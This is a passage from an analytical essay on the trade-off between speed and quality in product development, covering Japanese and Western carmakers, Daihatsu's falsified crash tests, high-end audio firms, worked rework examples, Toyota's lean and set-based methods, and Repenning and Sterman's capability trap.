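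The change did not make Western projects noticeably more efficient. Nobeoka and Fujimoto found no significant link between the in-house share and engineering hours at American or European firms. At Japanese firms, a higher in-house share now went with fewer hours. They hypothesize that Japanese carmakers were trying to cut lead time so far that a supplier could no longer design a part on its own while the rest of the car was still changing. So the carmakers brought suppliers' engineers into their own offices, more than 1,600 at one company. The drawings then counted as in-house work, regardless of who paid the engineers.

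New software did not close the gap either. By the late 1990s, American firms drew almost all their parts in 3D, compared with only about half at Japanese firms, but American projects still took more hours. Western firms also greatly increased their project managers' authority, although these managers had less say than Japanese ones over the car's concept and marketing.

Perhaps the hardest thing to copy was the small size of Japanese teams. In the late 1990s, the average Japanese project had 105 people working on it more or less full time for at least a year, compared with 424 for the average American project and 348 for the average European one. Japanese engineers covered a wider range of work, whereas Western labour markets divide engineering into narrow professions that a single firm cannot easily merge. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' account of firms that borrow one practice at a time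 and are disappointed, although a survey of this kind cannot show that the missing practices caused the disappointing results.

The 2004 paper shows that a lead in efficiency persisted, but it does not measure defects or how much buyers liked the cars, so it leaves open whether the leaders' cars were any better. There is reason to wonder whether they were, since Japanese firms had just had some trouble with their designs.

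### Over-elaborate designs

Japanese carmakers had become so good at developing new models that they developed too many. In *International Comparison of Product Development Performance in the Automotive Industry*, Fujimoto (1996) concluded that they had relied too heavily on the abilities that made them successful, which led to "excessive design". In *A Case of the Capability Evolution*, Fujimoto (1998) calls the problem "fat design". It included too many variants, overly frequent model changes, too many parts unique to one model, and specifications and quality beyond what the product needed.

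Fujimoto's explanation for this tendency is that carmakers compete over years by building up their abilities, without knowing how good their rivals will be or how much ability the market will reward. The firms that improve fastest are therefore the most likely to overshoot. He accepts that the Japanese boom of the late 1980s, when customers spent freely, played a part, but notes that the tendency began before the boom.

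The survey figures are consistent with this. The average Japanese project covered about two body types in the first half of the 1980s and three in the late 1980s, and its engineering hours rose by over 40%. Average lead time rose from 41 months in the early 1980s to 51 in the early 1990s. So these firms slowed down when they made their products more elaborate, much as the trade-off view predicts.

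They then simplified their designs, which accounted for most of the cost savings that Toyota and other Japanese carmakers made in 1993 and 1994, according to Fujimoto. The share of new parts fell from 73% in the early 1990s to 61% in the late 1990s, and lead time dropped back to 43 months. But some firms simplified too much. Buyers found a few of the simplified models dull or badly put together as a whole, and those models lost market share even though they were cheap.

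Simpler cars do not account for the whole recovery in speed, because development time also fell, from about 50 months to 45, in the adjusted figures, which allow for new parts. But after this episode it is hard to argue that firms became faster in the late 1990s without giving up any design quality. More engineering does not always mean higher quality, though, since some of the work that firms dropped had been of little value to anyone.

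### Korean and Chinese carmakers

In the 1995 follow-up, Ellison and colleagues found that the Korean firms were relatively efficient in lead time and engineering hours, the two measures that the 2004 study used, but that their cars had lower design quality. These firms would have looked successful on those two measures, so judging a developer by its speed can be misleading.

Korean carmakers' conformance quality was also poor at first. Quality Magazine's *Korean Vehicles Improve Initial Quality* (2004) reports that, in J.D. Power's surveys of new owners, Korean brands had 272 problems per 100 cars in 1998, 116 more than European brands. By 2004 they had 117, slightly fewer than European and American brands and six more than Japanese brands. So a firm that at first develops cars quickly but with many faults can greatly reduce those faults within a few years. But we would need to know how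 Korean lead times and design quality changed over those six years to say whether speed and quality improved together.

Chinese carmakers now have the reputation for speed that Japanese ones had in the 1980s. The surveys that grew out of the Harvard study can't show whether it is deserved, since they included no Chinese firms and their last cars went on sale in the 1990s. In *Complexity explosion and capability building in the world auto industry*, Fujimoto (2011) described locally designed Chinese cars as modular, meaning that a firm can put them together largely from standard parts. Using a standard part saves time, as reusing one from an older model does, and may likewise reduce design quality somewhat, so a short lead time should be interpreted with some caution. But that description is of cars from 15 years ago, and today's electric models may be quite different.

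A fair comparison would match Chinese cars with similar cars from older rivals and measure lead time in the same way for both. To compare quality, it would need owners' reports of faults in cars of the same age, recalls per car sold, and independent crash tests. These measures can give different results, since a car may protect its occupants very well in a crash and still have unreliable electronics. A model launched in 2025 has also had little time to rust or wear out. Until the evidence on quality is as good as the evidence on speed, it is best to treat Chinese firms as faster but not yet shown to make better cars.

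### When the schedule wins: Daihatsu

In April 2023 Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted that it had falsified crash-test results for four models, affecting 88,000 cars built in Thailand and Malaysia (Manila Bulletin, 2023). An independent committee then found 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, covering 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Some involved false test results or manipulated data, and others involved test procedures that the rules did not allow. The earliest case went back to 1989, and Fortune (2023) reports that the irregularities became more common from 2014.

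The committee put much of the blame on the schedule. In its summary, which Manila Bulletin quotes, it cited "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule". It also criticised managers for lacking expertise and described a workplace where nobody would have noticed the cheating. According to Top Gear Philippines, the committee named "management's promotion of short-term development" as the true cause in its report.

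Makoto Kaiami, the lawyer who chaired the committee, said the company wanted to pass each crash test at the first attempt to avoid the cost of a second, since every test destroys a car. Daily Sabah quotes him describing the attitude as "no failure can be forgiven". CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* reports that he also said the pressure kept staff from reporting problems to their superiors. He held the management responsible.

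Daihatsu's engineers had a tight schedule, managers who did not understand the work and, in effect, a rule that tests must not fail. The schedule alone cannot fully explain the falsified crash tests, because plenty of firms set tight schedules without their engineers falsifying tests. But a crash test is meant to find faults while there is still time to fix them, so a failed test is no use to the engineer who ran it if the schedule has no room for a second attempt.

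Toyota and Daihatsu said they knew of no resulting accidents, so the problems with the paperwork may not have made the cars unsafe. But such a company would still look both fast and good in its own figures, which could mislead anyone who uses company data to study product development. The cars in the Harvard study are probably not affected, because the earliest known case came two years after the last of them went on sale. The 1990s surveys could be affected if Daihatsu was one of the nine Japanese firms.

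### Slower and better: high-end audio

In the late 1990s a team at Cambridge set out to repeat the Harvard study in another industry. They chose expensive hi-fi equipment, such as amplifiers and loudspeakers, because Japan, Britain and North America each had a reasonable number of firms making it. *Developing Consumer Electronics Products* (Oliver, Dewberry and Dostaler, 2000) reports interviews with 38 companies, 21 of which supplied detailed figures on 31 projects.

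| | Japan | UK | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| Lead time (weeks) | 84 | 48 | 71 |
| Engineering hours per new part | 106 | 20 | 41 |
| Warranty claims per million units | 716 | 15,419 | 13,969 |
| Products that won a press award | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Late changes to requirements | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The Japanese firms were the slowest and used the most engineering hours, but they made the best products. Their warranty claims were about a twentieth of the Western level, and the specialist press gave their products more awards, which is some evidence that the designs were better too. Their production stabilised within two or three weeks of starting a new product, while Western factories took two to three times as long. Oliver and colleagues suspect that British firms were quick because they took short cuts early on, which caused problems later. A production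 manager at one British company said that six of every hundred units it shipped came back.

Extra time alone did little to improve quality. North American firms took 23 weeks longer than British ones and spent twice the hours on each new part, yet their products were only slightly more reliable and won only a few more awards. This complicates what otherwise looks like a plain trade-off between speed and quality. The Japanese firms also used their time differently, with about 37% of their effort coming before they froze the basic design and 9% after volume production began, compared with 29% and 19% in Britain.

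Four projects from three firms are a small sample, and a 75% award rate here means three of four products. The Japanese firms were also divisions of large corporations, with average sales about 30 times those of the British companies, so a design fault would have been repeated over a much longer production run and was more worth preventing. The British and North American firms tended to have their engineers and factory on the same site, and could fix some problems after production had started. Japanese firms sold to many countries and had to reconcile what their European and American customers wanted, which would explain some of the late changes.

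The hours are also not quite comparable with those in the car study, because the Harvard researchers left out manufacturing engineering. That work took nearly half the time on one Japanese audio project.

The Japanese approach did not clearly lead to better commercial results. Western products beat their sales forecasts by about 30%, against 22% for Japanese ones, and the Western companies had profit margins of 5% to 7% when the Japanese divisions were making less than 1%. Enthusiasts who liked a British amplifier for its sound may not have minded much if it needed a repair. A British firm that knew its customers could reasonably have decided that a year of extra testing was not worth it, which would be a real choice of speed over conformance quality.

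### Chemicals, machinery and major innovations

Mansfield was thinking of his own surveys when he warned against extending the car results to other industries. For *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), he asked 50 Japanese and 75 American firms how long they and their foreign rivals took to get from the start of applied research to a launch. A ratio of American to Japanese time above 1 means that the Americans were slower.

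| Industry | US time ÷ Japanese time, as American firms saw it | As Japanese firms saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Rubber | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Electrical equipment | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Instruments | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Metals | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| Chemicals, including drugs | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| All six industries | 1.06 | 1.18 |

Both sides agreed that Japanese firms were faster in machinery and rubber, though many of the rubber figures rest on few observations. In chemicals and drugs, the two sides were about equally fast. Firms sometimes had to guess at their rivals' times, which probably explains some of the disagreement over instruments and electrical equipment. The average Japanese advantage is much smaller than in cars, where Western firms were about 45% slower by the simple averages of the 1980s.

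Mansfield then compared 30 pairs of Japanese and American firms of similar size in the same industry, using only each firm's figures on its own projects. He separated products based on technology from outside the firm, many of which imitated something already on sale, from those based on the firm's own technology. The Japanese firms had a clear advantage with outside technology and no significant advantage with their own. They developed products about 25% faster and for half as much money with outside technology as with their own, while American firms took almost as long with outside technology as with their own. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation*, a fuller report covering about 200 firms, reaches the same conclusion.

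In the discussion of the car study by Clark and colleagues, Mansfield added that the Japanese advantage was greater for fairly modest improvements than for major innovations from a firm's own research. New car models were the kind of product at which Japanese firms excelled. Clark and colleagues more or less agree with this description, since they say the projects they studied involved little doubt about whether the technology would work.

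Industrial robots fit the pattern even though the technology was new at the time, because the robot was largely an American invention that Japanese firms had taken up and improved. Japanese makers developed robots 20% to 30% faster than American makers did, and for about 10% less.

Mansfield did not measure quality, but experts judged that the products of each pair of firms were reasonably similar, so it is unlikely that the faster firms were simply launching worse ones. American firms spent 17% of the cost of an innovation on starting up production, compared with 10% for Japanese firms. Mansfield thought this might partly be because the Americans had more difficulty reaching the quality they wanted. If so, the Japanese firms were paying for quality earlier, when they spent 44% of the cost on tooling, equipment and factories, compared with 23% for the American firms.

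### The conditions that recur

The clearest cases of firms that developed products both quickly and well involve familiar technology. Cars are difficult to develop because thousands of parts affect one another, but their basic layout changes slowly. Nobeoka and Fujimoto argue that this is why a carmaker benefits from decades of learning how to coordinate its engineers. They think that if the layout changed every few years and the parts simply plugged together, a firm would gain more from being able to find the world's best parts and design a new layout around them. Fujimoto (1997), in *Japanese Automobile Product Development in the 1990s*, likewise warns that the right remedy for a struggling industry depends on its type of product. Mansfield's results also fit this pattern, since the Japanese lead disappeared when firms had to develop the technology themselves.

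Repeated, similar projects also seem to help. By the late 1990s, engineers at some Japanese carmakers had worked alongside production specialists for so long that they knew, without asking, how to design a part the factory could make, and they had written much of that knowledge down in manuals. But repetition alone is not enough to make a firm fast. The Japanese audio engineers had been with their companies for 13 years on average, well above the Western figures, and they still took the longest.

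The third condition is that engineers find out quickly when something is wrong and are free to act on it. Fujimoto and Takeishi report that some Japanese carmakers cut the time from final design to launch from 30 months to 20 or less, mainly by solving more problems before they built the first prototype. Daihatsu's engineers had test results too, but they were not free to report a bad one. The audio firms' experience suggests that a company must also have a reason to care about faults before launch, such as a long production run or customers who will not put up with repairs.

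These conditions come from comparing a handful of cases after the fact. Japanese carmakers had all of them, so the comparison cannot show which ones matter most, or whether a firm with only two would get some of the benefit or none. The conditions can also lapse. Fujimoto thinks Toyota's recall troubles around 2010 arose because its cars had become too complex for its design capabilities.

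## Why would quality practice shorten development?

Most explanations of how a firm could finish sooner by taking more care involve rework, which means redoing work that turned out to be faulty. A fault usually takes longer to fix the later someone finds it, because other people have built on it by then. An engineer can correct a wrong dimension on a drawing in minutes, but fixing the mistake can take weeks once toolmakers have cut a steel die to that dimension.

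### A project with 100 faults

Suppose a project involves 40 weeks of work, in which the engineers introduce 100 faults. Each fault takes 0.1 week to fix if they find it early and 0.5 week if they find it in final testing. Final testing finds 90% of the faults that reach it, and the rest reach customers. The firm can run early checks, which take four weeks in total and catch 60 of the faults.

| | No early checks | Early checks |
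|---|---|---|
| Original work (weeks) | 40 | 40 |
| Running the checks | 0 | 4 |
| Early fixes | 0 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 |
| Late fixes | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 36 × 0.5 = 18 |
| Total (weeks) | 85 | 68 |
| Faults that reach customers | 10 | 4 |

The checks save 17 weeks and also leave the customers with fewer faults. But this depends on how long a late fix takes. If we call that time L, the project takes

without checks: 40 + 90L

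with checks: 40 + 4 + 6 + 36L = 50 + 36L

The project takes the same time with or without checks when 54L = 10, so L is about 0.185 week. If late fixes are quicker than that, the checks slow the project down. With L at 0.15, for instance, the project takes 53.5 weeks without checks and 55.4 with them. Six fewer faults reach customers when the firm uses the checks, so it faces an ordinary trade-off between speed and quality.

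Early checks save time only if the firm would otherwise have done the rework, so the saving also shrinks when final testing is poor. Suppose final testing finds only 20% of the faults that reach it, and a late fix again takes 0.5 week. Without early checks, the project takes 50 weeks and 80 faults escape. With them, it takes 54 weeks and 32 escape. The checks spare the customer far more faults here than in the original example, but they lengthen the project because the firm was never going to fix most of those faults before launch.

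The example also assumes that all the fixing is on the critical path. If other engineers could make the fixes while the main work continued, the checks would save engineering hours but might not shorten lead time. The example further assumes that the checks never raise false alarms and that final testing takes no time. Finally, it assumes that faults that reach customers cost the firm nothing, which understates the value of the checks.

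The example also assumes that every fix works. If one late fix in five introduced a new fault, the project would take about 95 weeks without checks and 72 with them, so the checks would save more time. If each late fix introduced slightly more than one new fault, the project would never end. David Ford, an engineer at Texas A&M University, argues that rework can overwhelm progress within a single project.

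### Stopping to fix a fault where it arises

American carmakers of the 1950s and 1960s made parts in huge lots and tested a sample from each. If the sample was good enough, they accepted the whole lot, including some defective parts. They also kept large stocks of parts between machines so a breakdown at one would not idle the next.

Cusumano, in *Manufacturing Innovation*, describes how Toyota changed under Taiichi Ohno, a production manager who had worked for a maker of loom machinery. Around 1949, Ohno asked production workers to inspect their own work. In 1955, Toyota put buttons on its assembly lines so that workers could stop production when they noticed a defect. These practices became part of what is now called lean production.

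Stopping a whole line because of one bad part lets workers look for the cause while the machine is still in the state that produced the fault and its operator can remember what just happened. If the line keeps running, the same cause goes on producing bad parts.

Small stocks of parts also help, because workers find faults sooner. Suppose a machine makes 100 parts a day, and 1,000 parts are waiting in a pile for the next worker. If the machine starts making bad parts, the next worker won't reach one for ten days, and by then the machine will have made 1,000 of them. With a pile of 50, it takes half a day. Cusumano adds that workers paid more attention once they could no longer rely on spare parts to cover a mistake.

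Small lots would have been impractical without quick changeovers. Toyota's workers once needed two or three hours to change the dies in a stamping press. A press that runs for three hours after each three-hour change is idle half the time. By 1971 Toyota had cut the change to three minutes, which would leave the same press idle less than 2% of the time. Small lots and quick changeovers are therefore complements in Milgrom and Roberts' sense.

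Toyota's output of vehicles per worker tripled between 1955 and 1957 and rose another 60% by 1964. The company turned over its inventory three times in 1950 and 38 times a year by the mid-1980s. It is hard to say how much of the productivity gain came from faster inventory turnover, because Toyota was changing many things at once. By 1963, for example, managers were asking each worker to run about five machines. Nissan also matched or passed American productivity by the late 1960s, with more automation and larger inventories than Toyota, so a carmaker could evidently reach that level without cutting inventory as far as Toyota did.

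Repenning and Sterman (2002) give a more detailed case in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*. They studied a division of an American carmaker that made electronic components. Its plants held large stocks, and a machine could produce many bad parts before anyone noticed. Materials managers had tried to reduce the stocks, but each time, shortages idled some machines and the plant managers demanded the stocks back.

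A new general manager of manufacturing calculated that one product took 18 days to go through the plant, and that workers did useful work on it for 0.5% of that time. The manager made each plant measure this percentage and had almost every operator trained to manage bottlenecks. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time to make a product fell from about 15 days to less than one. Quality also improved, and the division no longer needed two of the five new factories it had planned.

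This is good evidence that a factory can become both faster and better, but product development is different. A pile of parts on a factory floor is easy to see. Laura Black, who studies product development, points out that unfinished development work often isn't visible, especially in the early stages. The nearest equivalent to a pile of parts is a stack of finished drawings that nobody has tried to make anything from, which a manager could easily overlook.

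### Removing the cause

W. Edwards Deming, Joseph Juran and Philip Crosby, whose books did much to spread quality management, including Crosby's *Quality Is Free*, wanted firms to prevent faults. The argument relies on the fact that correcting a fault does not remove its cause. For example, a firm that corrects bad parts without replacing the worn cutting tool that made them will have to keep correcting parts.

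The engineers in the example still made 100 mistakes with the early checks in place. Suppose 30 of those mistakes came from one cause, perhaps a design standard that the factory could not meet, and that correcting the standard took ten weeks. That would leave 70 mistakes. If the checks still caught 60% of them, the project would take 60.8 weeks instead of 68, plus the ten weeks spent on the standard. The firm would lose about three weeks on this project and save about seven on every similar one after it.

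Prevention therefore suits a firm that repeatedly does the same kind of project, as carmakers do. A firm that develops one product and then moves on to something quite different might be right not to invest in it. The gains also take longer to arrive for some processes than for others. Repenning and Sterman cite work by Arthur Schneiderman on how long firms take to halve the faults from a process. It often takes less than a year for a fairly simple process, such as running a machine tool, but several years or more for product development.

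Repenning and Sterman complain that the founders of quality management gave plenty of instructions but little theory about why the practices were necessary, or what would happen to a firm that ignored some of them. The founders' claims are therefore hard to test except by looking at what happened to firms that followed the advice. The faults they had in mind were mostly failures of conformance, although preventing those may give engineers more time to improve the design.

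### Finding problems before there is a car

Some rework happens even when nobody has made a mistake. Two engineers can each design a good part and then discover that both parts need the same space under the bonnet. Nobeoka and Fujimoto report that such clashes account for many of the problems in fitting a car's design together.

In *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving*, Thomke and Fujimoto (1998) use the term "front-loading" for finding and solving such problems in the earlier phases of a project. They argue that it reduces time and cost and leaves the firm with more resources for new ideas. They describe two ways to do it. A firm can carry knowledge over from earlier projects, so that engineers do not have to rediscover old problems. It can also use new technology and methods, such as computer models, to find new problems sooner.

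Nobeoka and Fujimoto think front-loading is why Japanese carmakers continued to need fewer engineering hours than Western firms. In the 1980s, when a Japanese firm finished its first prototype, the designers, production engineers, testers and suppliers' engineers worked together on the prototype's problems. Western firms often couldn't, because they had not yet chosen suppliers for many of the parts. By the early 1990s, Western firms had begun to involve suppliers and production engineers earlier, and seemed about to catch up.

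The Japanese firms then started looking for problems before they built the prototype. One manager described engineers covering the walls of a room with two-dimensional drawings, which everyone checked carefully. This is difficult because the checkers must imagine hundreds of parts in three dimensions, and people who are good at finding faults in a real car may not be used to reading drawings. But an engineer at one firm said that in the 1980s they had often discovered clashes between parts only in the prototype, and by the mid-1990s they found most of them in the drawings.

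Three-dimensional design software makes engineers' work much easier, but American firms did not catch up by using more of it. Among the seven Japanese projects with data, those that used more 3D design seemed to need fewer engineering hours. Nobeoka and Fujimoto suggest that the software helps most when a firm has already organised its engineers to solve problems early. Seven projects are too few to be sure of this, and the account of how the firms found problems earlier comes mainly from their engineers.

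### Keeping several designs open

Toyota seems at first to do the reverse of this. Ward, Liker and colleagues (1995) found in *The Second Toyota Paradox* that Toyota's engineers and managers tried to delay decisions and gave suppliers firm specifications very late. Its suppliers also built a seemingly absurd number of prototypes in some cases, while most firms that tried to speed up development wanted to settle specifications quickly and build fewer prototypes.

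Ward and colleagues call the method set-based concurrent engineering, because the engineers work with a set of possible designs and gradually narrow it. For example, if a carmaker tells a supplier to make a headlamp 34 centimetres wide and later changes the width to 32, the supplier may have to start again. If the carmaker instead gives a range of 30 to 36 centimetres, the supplier can develop several lamps, and a later decision rules out only some of them.

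A simple calculation shows why this can save time. Suppose each design has a 40% chance of failing its tests, and replacing it then delays the project by 20 weeks. With one design, the expected delay is 8 weeks. With three designs, if their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the expected delay is about 1.3 weeks. The firm pays for two extra designs, so it is partly buying speed in the way Scherer described. It can also choose among the designs that pass, which could improve the product.

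Toyota can delay a decision and still look for problems early. Testing several lamps shows the engineers what is wrong with each one before they commit to any. Delay can also improve design quality. Nobeoka and Fujimoto report that in the 1990s Japanese carmakers needed 16 or 17 months from casting the dies for a car's side panels to putting the car on sale, compared with 24 months for Western firms. The Japanese firms used the difference to settle the styling later, when they knew more about buyers' current tastes, so working faster made it easier to design a good car.

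The evidence for the set-based method is fairly thin. Ward and colleagues questioned 15 suppliers and interviewed engineers and managers at Toyota and a few other carmakers. Their interviewees at Toyota were generally more senior than those elsewhere. Toyota's engineers also disagreed about how deliberate the delays were. Some said they would order castings before fixing the main dimensions only if the project was behind schedule, so part of what looks like a method may be a result of running late.

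It is also hard to show that the method made Toyota faster than its rivals, because companies start timing development at different points. Toyota's engineers claimed that Chrysler's engineers had spent twice as long on body development before management approved the project, which is when the official timing began.

### What the designers told the toolmakers

The 1987 study by Clark and colleagues has some of the best evidence on rework in car development. They looked closely at the dies that press sheet steel into doors, roofs and other body panels. Dies are expensive, take a long time to make and are on the critical path. Toolmakers start late if they wait for the final drawings, but if they start earlier, they may have to redo some work when the drawings change.

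| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of formal releases of drawings | 3 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Contact between designers and production engineers | Frequent, often informal | Mostly large formal meetings | Mostly formal, infrequent |
| Prototypes when testing began | Close enough to the real car | Often not close enough | Treated as perfect |
| Engineering changes as a share of body-die cost | 10–20% | 30–50% | 10–30% |
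| Surprises for engineers at later stages | Moderate | Frequent | Infrequent |
| Projects that launched late | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |

Japanese toolmakers began designing dies before the first prototype was complete, while American toolmakers began afterwards. Yet Japanese firms spent a much smaller share of their die costs on changes, which suggests that starting early is not enough to cause rework.

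Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to communication. Japanese designers released unfinished drawings and kept talking to the toolmakers, who told them what would be hard to make. Rounded corners, for instance, are easier to mould precisely than square ones but harder to machine. American designers passed on most of their information in large batches, so an engineer at the next stage could work for weeks from a wrong guess.

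The European firms don't fully fit this explanation. They spent little more than the Japanese on die changes and had the fewest surprises, but they were as slow as the Americans. They tended to finish one stage before starting the next, so they avoided rework by waiting. Overlapping the stages correlated with shorter lead times only in Japan (−0.64, compared with an insignificant 0.12 in the West). So good communication seems to save a lot of time only when firms use it to start later stages sooner.

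Clark and colleagues rightly call these conclusions tentative, because the table describes whole regions and some entries are their own judgements from interviews and documents. American firms may also have changed more dies for reasons unrelated to communication, such as marketing managers changing their minds. But the share of die cost spent on changes is close to a direct measure of late rework, and it was highest in the region where launches were most often late.

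### Strong project managers and small teams

A car company's departments, such as bodies, engines and testing, can each do a good job and still produce a bad car. Clark and colleagues compared three ways of preventing this. Some projects had no project manager and relied on the departments to coordinate. Others had a "lightweight" manager, who kept track of the work but had little say over what the car should be like. A few had a "heavyweight" manager, who was responsible for the whole car, dealt directly with the engineers and ranked about as high as the head of a major department.

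A heavyweight manager might save time by settling an argument between departments before either has designed much around its own answer. A manager with a clear idea of the finished car may also improve its design quality by stopping the departments from making conflicting design choices.

With controls for the type of car and the scope of the project, projects with heavyweight managers took 17.5 months less than those with no manager. They also used 4.6 million fewer engineering hours, after the correction for suppliers' work and reused parts. But there were only four heavyweight projects, most of them Japanese, and no Japanese project lacked a manager. When Clark and colleagues also controlled for whether a project was Japanese, the advantage fell to 3.4 million hours and 10.5 months, and the difference in months was no longer statistically significant. So heavyweight managers may well have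 saved a lot of engineering hours, but it's less clear that they shortened development.

Projects with smaller teams also tended to finish faster. The correlation between team size and project length was 0.61 after controlling for the car and the scope of the work. The average Japanese project had 485 engineers and technical staff, compared with just over 900 in the United States and Europe. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that large teams divide the work too finely. They had found that one company had an engineer for door locks, while another had a single engineer for the whole door system. Each time the work is divided further, there is another point where two people need to agree.

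Causation could run the other way, though. An eight-year project will have more people pass through it than a four-year one, and a manager whose project is in trouble will probably ask for more staff. Ward and colleagues found that Toyota's development teams were neither dedicated to one project nor located together, which counts against the view that the answer is a dedicated team in one room.

Scherer wondered why some companies didn't use strong project managers, since their advantages in complex projects had been well known for 25 years. He suggested that some firms might lack suitable people, or that internal politics might stop them from giving middle managers so much authority. The same question applies to most of the practices in this section.

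### Why firms miss the gains

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, offer an answer based on more than a dozen case studies. A group's output depends on how many hours people work and how much they get done in an hour, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Capability rises when people spend time on improvement, such as training or finding the causes of faults. If they stop, it declines, because machines wear out and procedures become outdated.

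When output falls short of the target, managers press people to work harder. People can only work so many hours, so they start taking time from improvement. Output goes up at first, because capability takes a while to decline. Then capability declines, output falls short again, and managers apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call the result of this feedback loop the capability trap. The loop can also run in the firm's favour, since a group that becomes more capable has more time to spend on further improvement.

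In a simple version with invented numbers, a team has 40 hours a week. It spends 36 on its main work, which produces 36 units, and 4 on improvement, which is just enough to keep its capability constant. If it spends nothing on improvement, its capability falls by 1% a week, and if it spends 8 hours, its capability rises by 1% a week.

| Units produced | No improvement | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
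| In week 1 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| In week 13 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Total for the first 13 weeks | 490 | 468 | 442 |
| In week 26 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| In week 52 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 53.2 |

A manager who reviews the team after three months will see that cutting improvement work gave the highest output and doubling it gave the lowest. The team that doubled it doesn't make up its lost output until about week 25. If the manager gives up at the review, the firm loses output during the dip and gets almost none of the benefit. No real team could keep improving at 1% a week for long, but the initial dip doesn't depend on sustaining that rate.

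Managers can also draw the wrong lesson about their staff. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager thinks people are slacking and demands more output. Each person finds two extra hours a week by taking fewer breaks and another four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth per person and concludes that each had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When capability later declines, it looks as if they have started slacking again.

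The carmaker's electronics division shows how this can happen in product development. After the success in its factories, the same general manager took charge of development and asked for a process that would raise output by 50% in two years. The process included three sensible ways to reduce rework. Engineers were to settle the customer's requirements before detailed design, build only one physical prototype, and put proven designs in a library for others to reuse.

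But the first projects still had the usual deadlines. The library was nearly empty, the new software did not run properly on the engineers' computers, and they had to learn it while doing their normal work. They redesigned much of the product late in the project and abandoned most of the new process to launch on time. One engineer told Repenning and Sterman, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." Senior managers blamed a lack of discipline. None of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had made a real difference to their job.

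The same division, under the same leader, succeeded with one programme and largely failed with the other, so it is unlikely that the leader was simply bad at introducing change. Improvement in the factories showed up within a year, in numbers that everyone could see. In development, people waited years for results and meanwhile judged the process by anecdote.

Pressure can also delay the discovery of faults. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone exaggerated their progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else would admit to a problem first. In the 100-fault project, this would turn early fixes into late ones. Daihatsu's engineers had a similar reason to hide bad news, and the results were worse.

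### When one late project delays the next

When a firm develops several products at once, problems with one can spread to the others. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) model a firm that launches one product a year. Each product gets a year of early work, such as finding out what customers want and choosing the technology, and then a year of design and testing. When engineers are scarce, managers give priority to the product closest to launch, so the next product gets less early work. That product then has more faults a year later, and fixing them takes engineers away from the product after it.

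In their main example, a firm that completes 60% of its early work this year will complete about 75% next year and nearly all of it the year after. A firm that completes 40% will complete only about 25% next year and eventually none. Two firms with the same staff and methods can therefore end up with very different records because one had a bad year. When the researchers simulated a single year with too much work, the firm recovered if the excess was 20% but never recovered if it was 25%.

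The model also implies that the more work a firm normally takes on, the smaller the shock that will push it past the tipping point, so to be safe it has to leave some of its engineers' time free. This is a little hard to reconcile with the Japanese carmakers, whose teams had very little slack and should have been the most vulnerable. Perhaps they needed less slack because they had so few late faults. Repenning and colleagues based the model on several years of close study at American manufacturers, which makes the mechanism believable, but the exact thresholds come from a simulation.

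### Getting out of the trap

The best numbers on escaping the capability trap come from maintenance, which differs from product development. In the early 1990s the chemical company Du Pont spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team at the company made a game about this problem, in which players who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise at first and then fall.

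Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not assigned at random, so the ones that joined may already have had better managers. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach, and its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

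One reason to be cautious about Repenning and Sterman's account is that it can explain almost any failure, since one can always say that a firm gave up too soon or didn't free enough time. They also picked the two programmes at the carmaker because one was a dramatic success and the other was not, so these two cases can't show how often such programmes work. Studies of many firms are better for estimating that. And some managers who put off improvement may be making a reasonable choice, if their firm needs cash now or their product will soon be obsolete.

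But that defense is hard to apply to every case. One team at the Lima refinery saved $1.5 million a year by stopping the plant from burning off butane. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000. Members of the team had known about the problem, and how to fix it, for eight years.

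## Do studies of many firms find the same pattern?

Researchers have surveyed many firms to find out how often care saves time. The best surveys cover car factories, where researchers could count hours and defects. But a factory can build cars efficiently even if they were developed slowly, and surveys of product development rely much more on managers' opinions.

### Hours and defects in car factories

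In 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared four car factories: a Toyota plant in Japan, two General Motors plants in the United States, and NUMMI, a Toyota-GM joint venture in California. *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil) describes how this comparison grew into a survey of 70 plants belonging to 24 companies. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) reports the results for the 62 plants that made mass-market cars.

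They measured productivity as hours of work per car, including those of managers and maintenance staff. Some plants make parts that others buy, so the researchers counted only tasks that nearly every plant does. They also adjusted for the size of the car, its optional equipment and staff absences. They measured conformance quality with a survey in which American buyers listed the faults in their new cars, and left out faults that the assembly plant could not have caused, such as a bad gearbox. If a plant sold no cars in the United States, they used the company's own records, scaled to match the survey.

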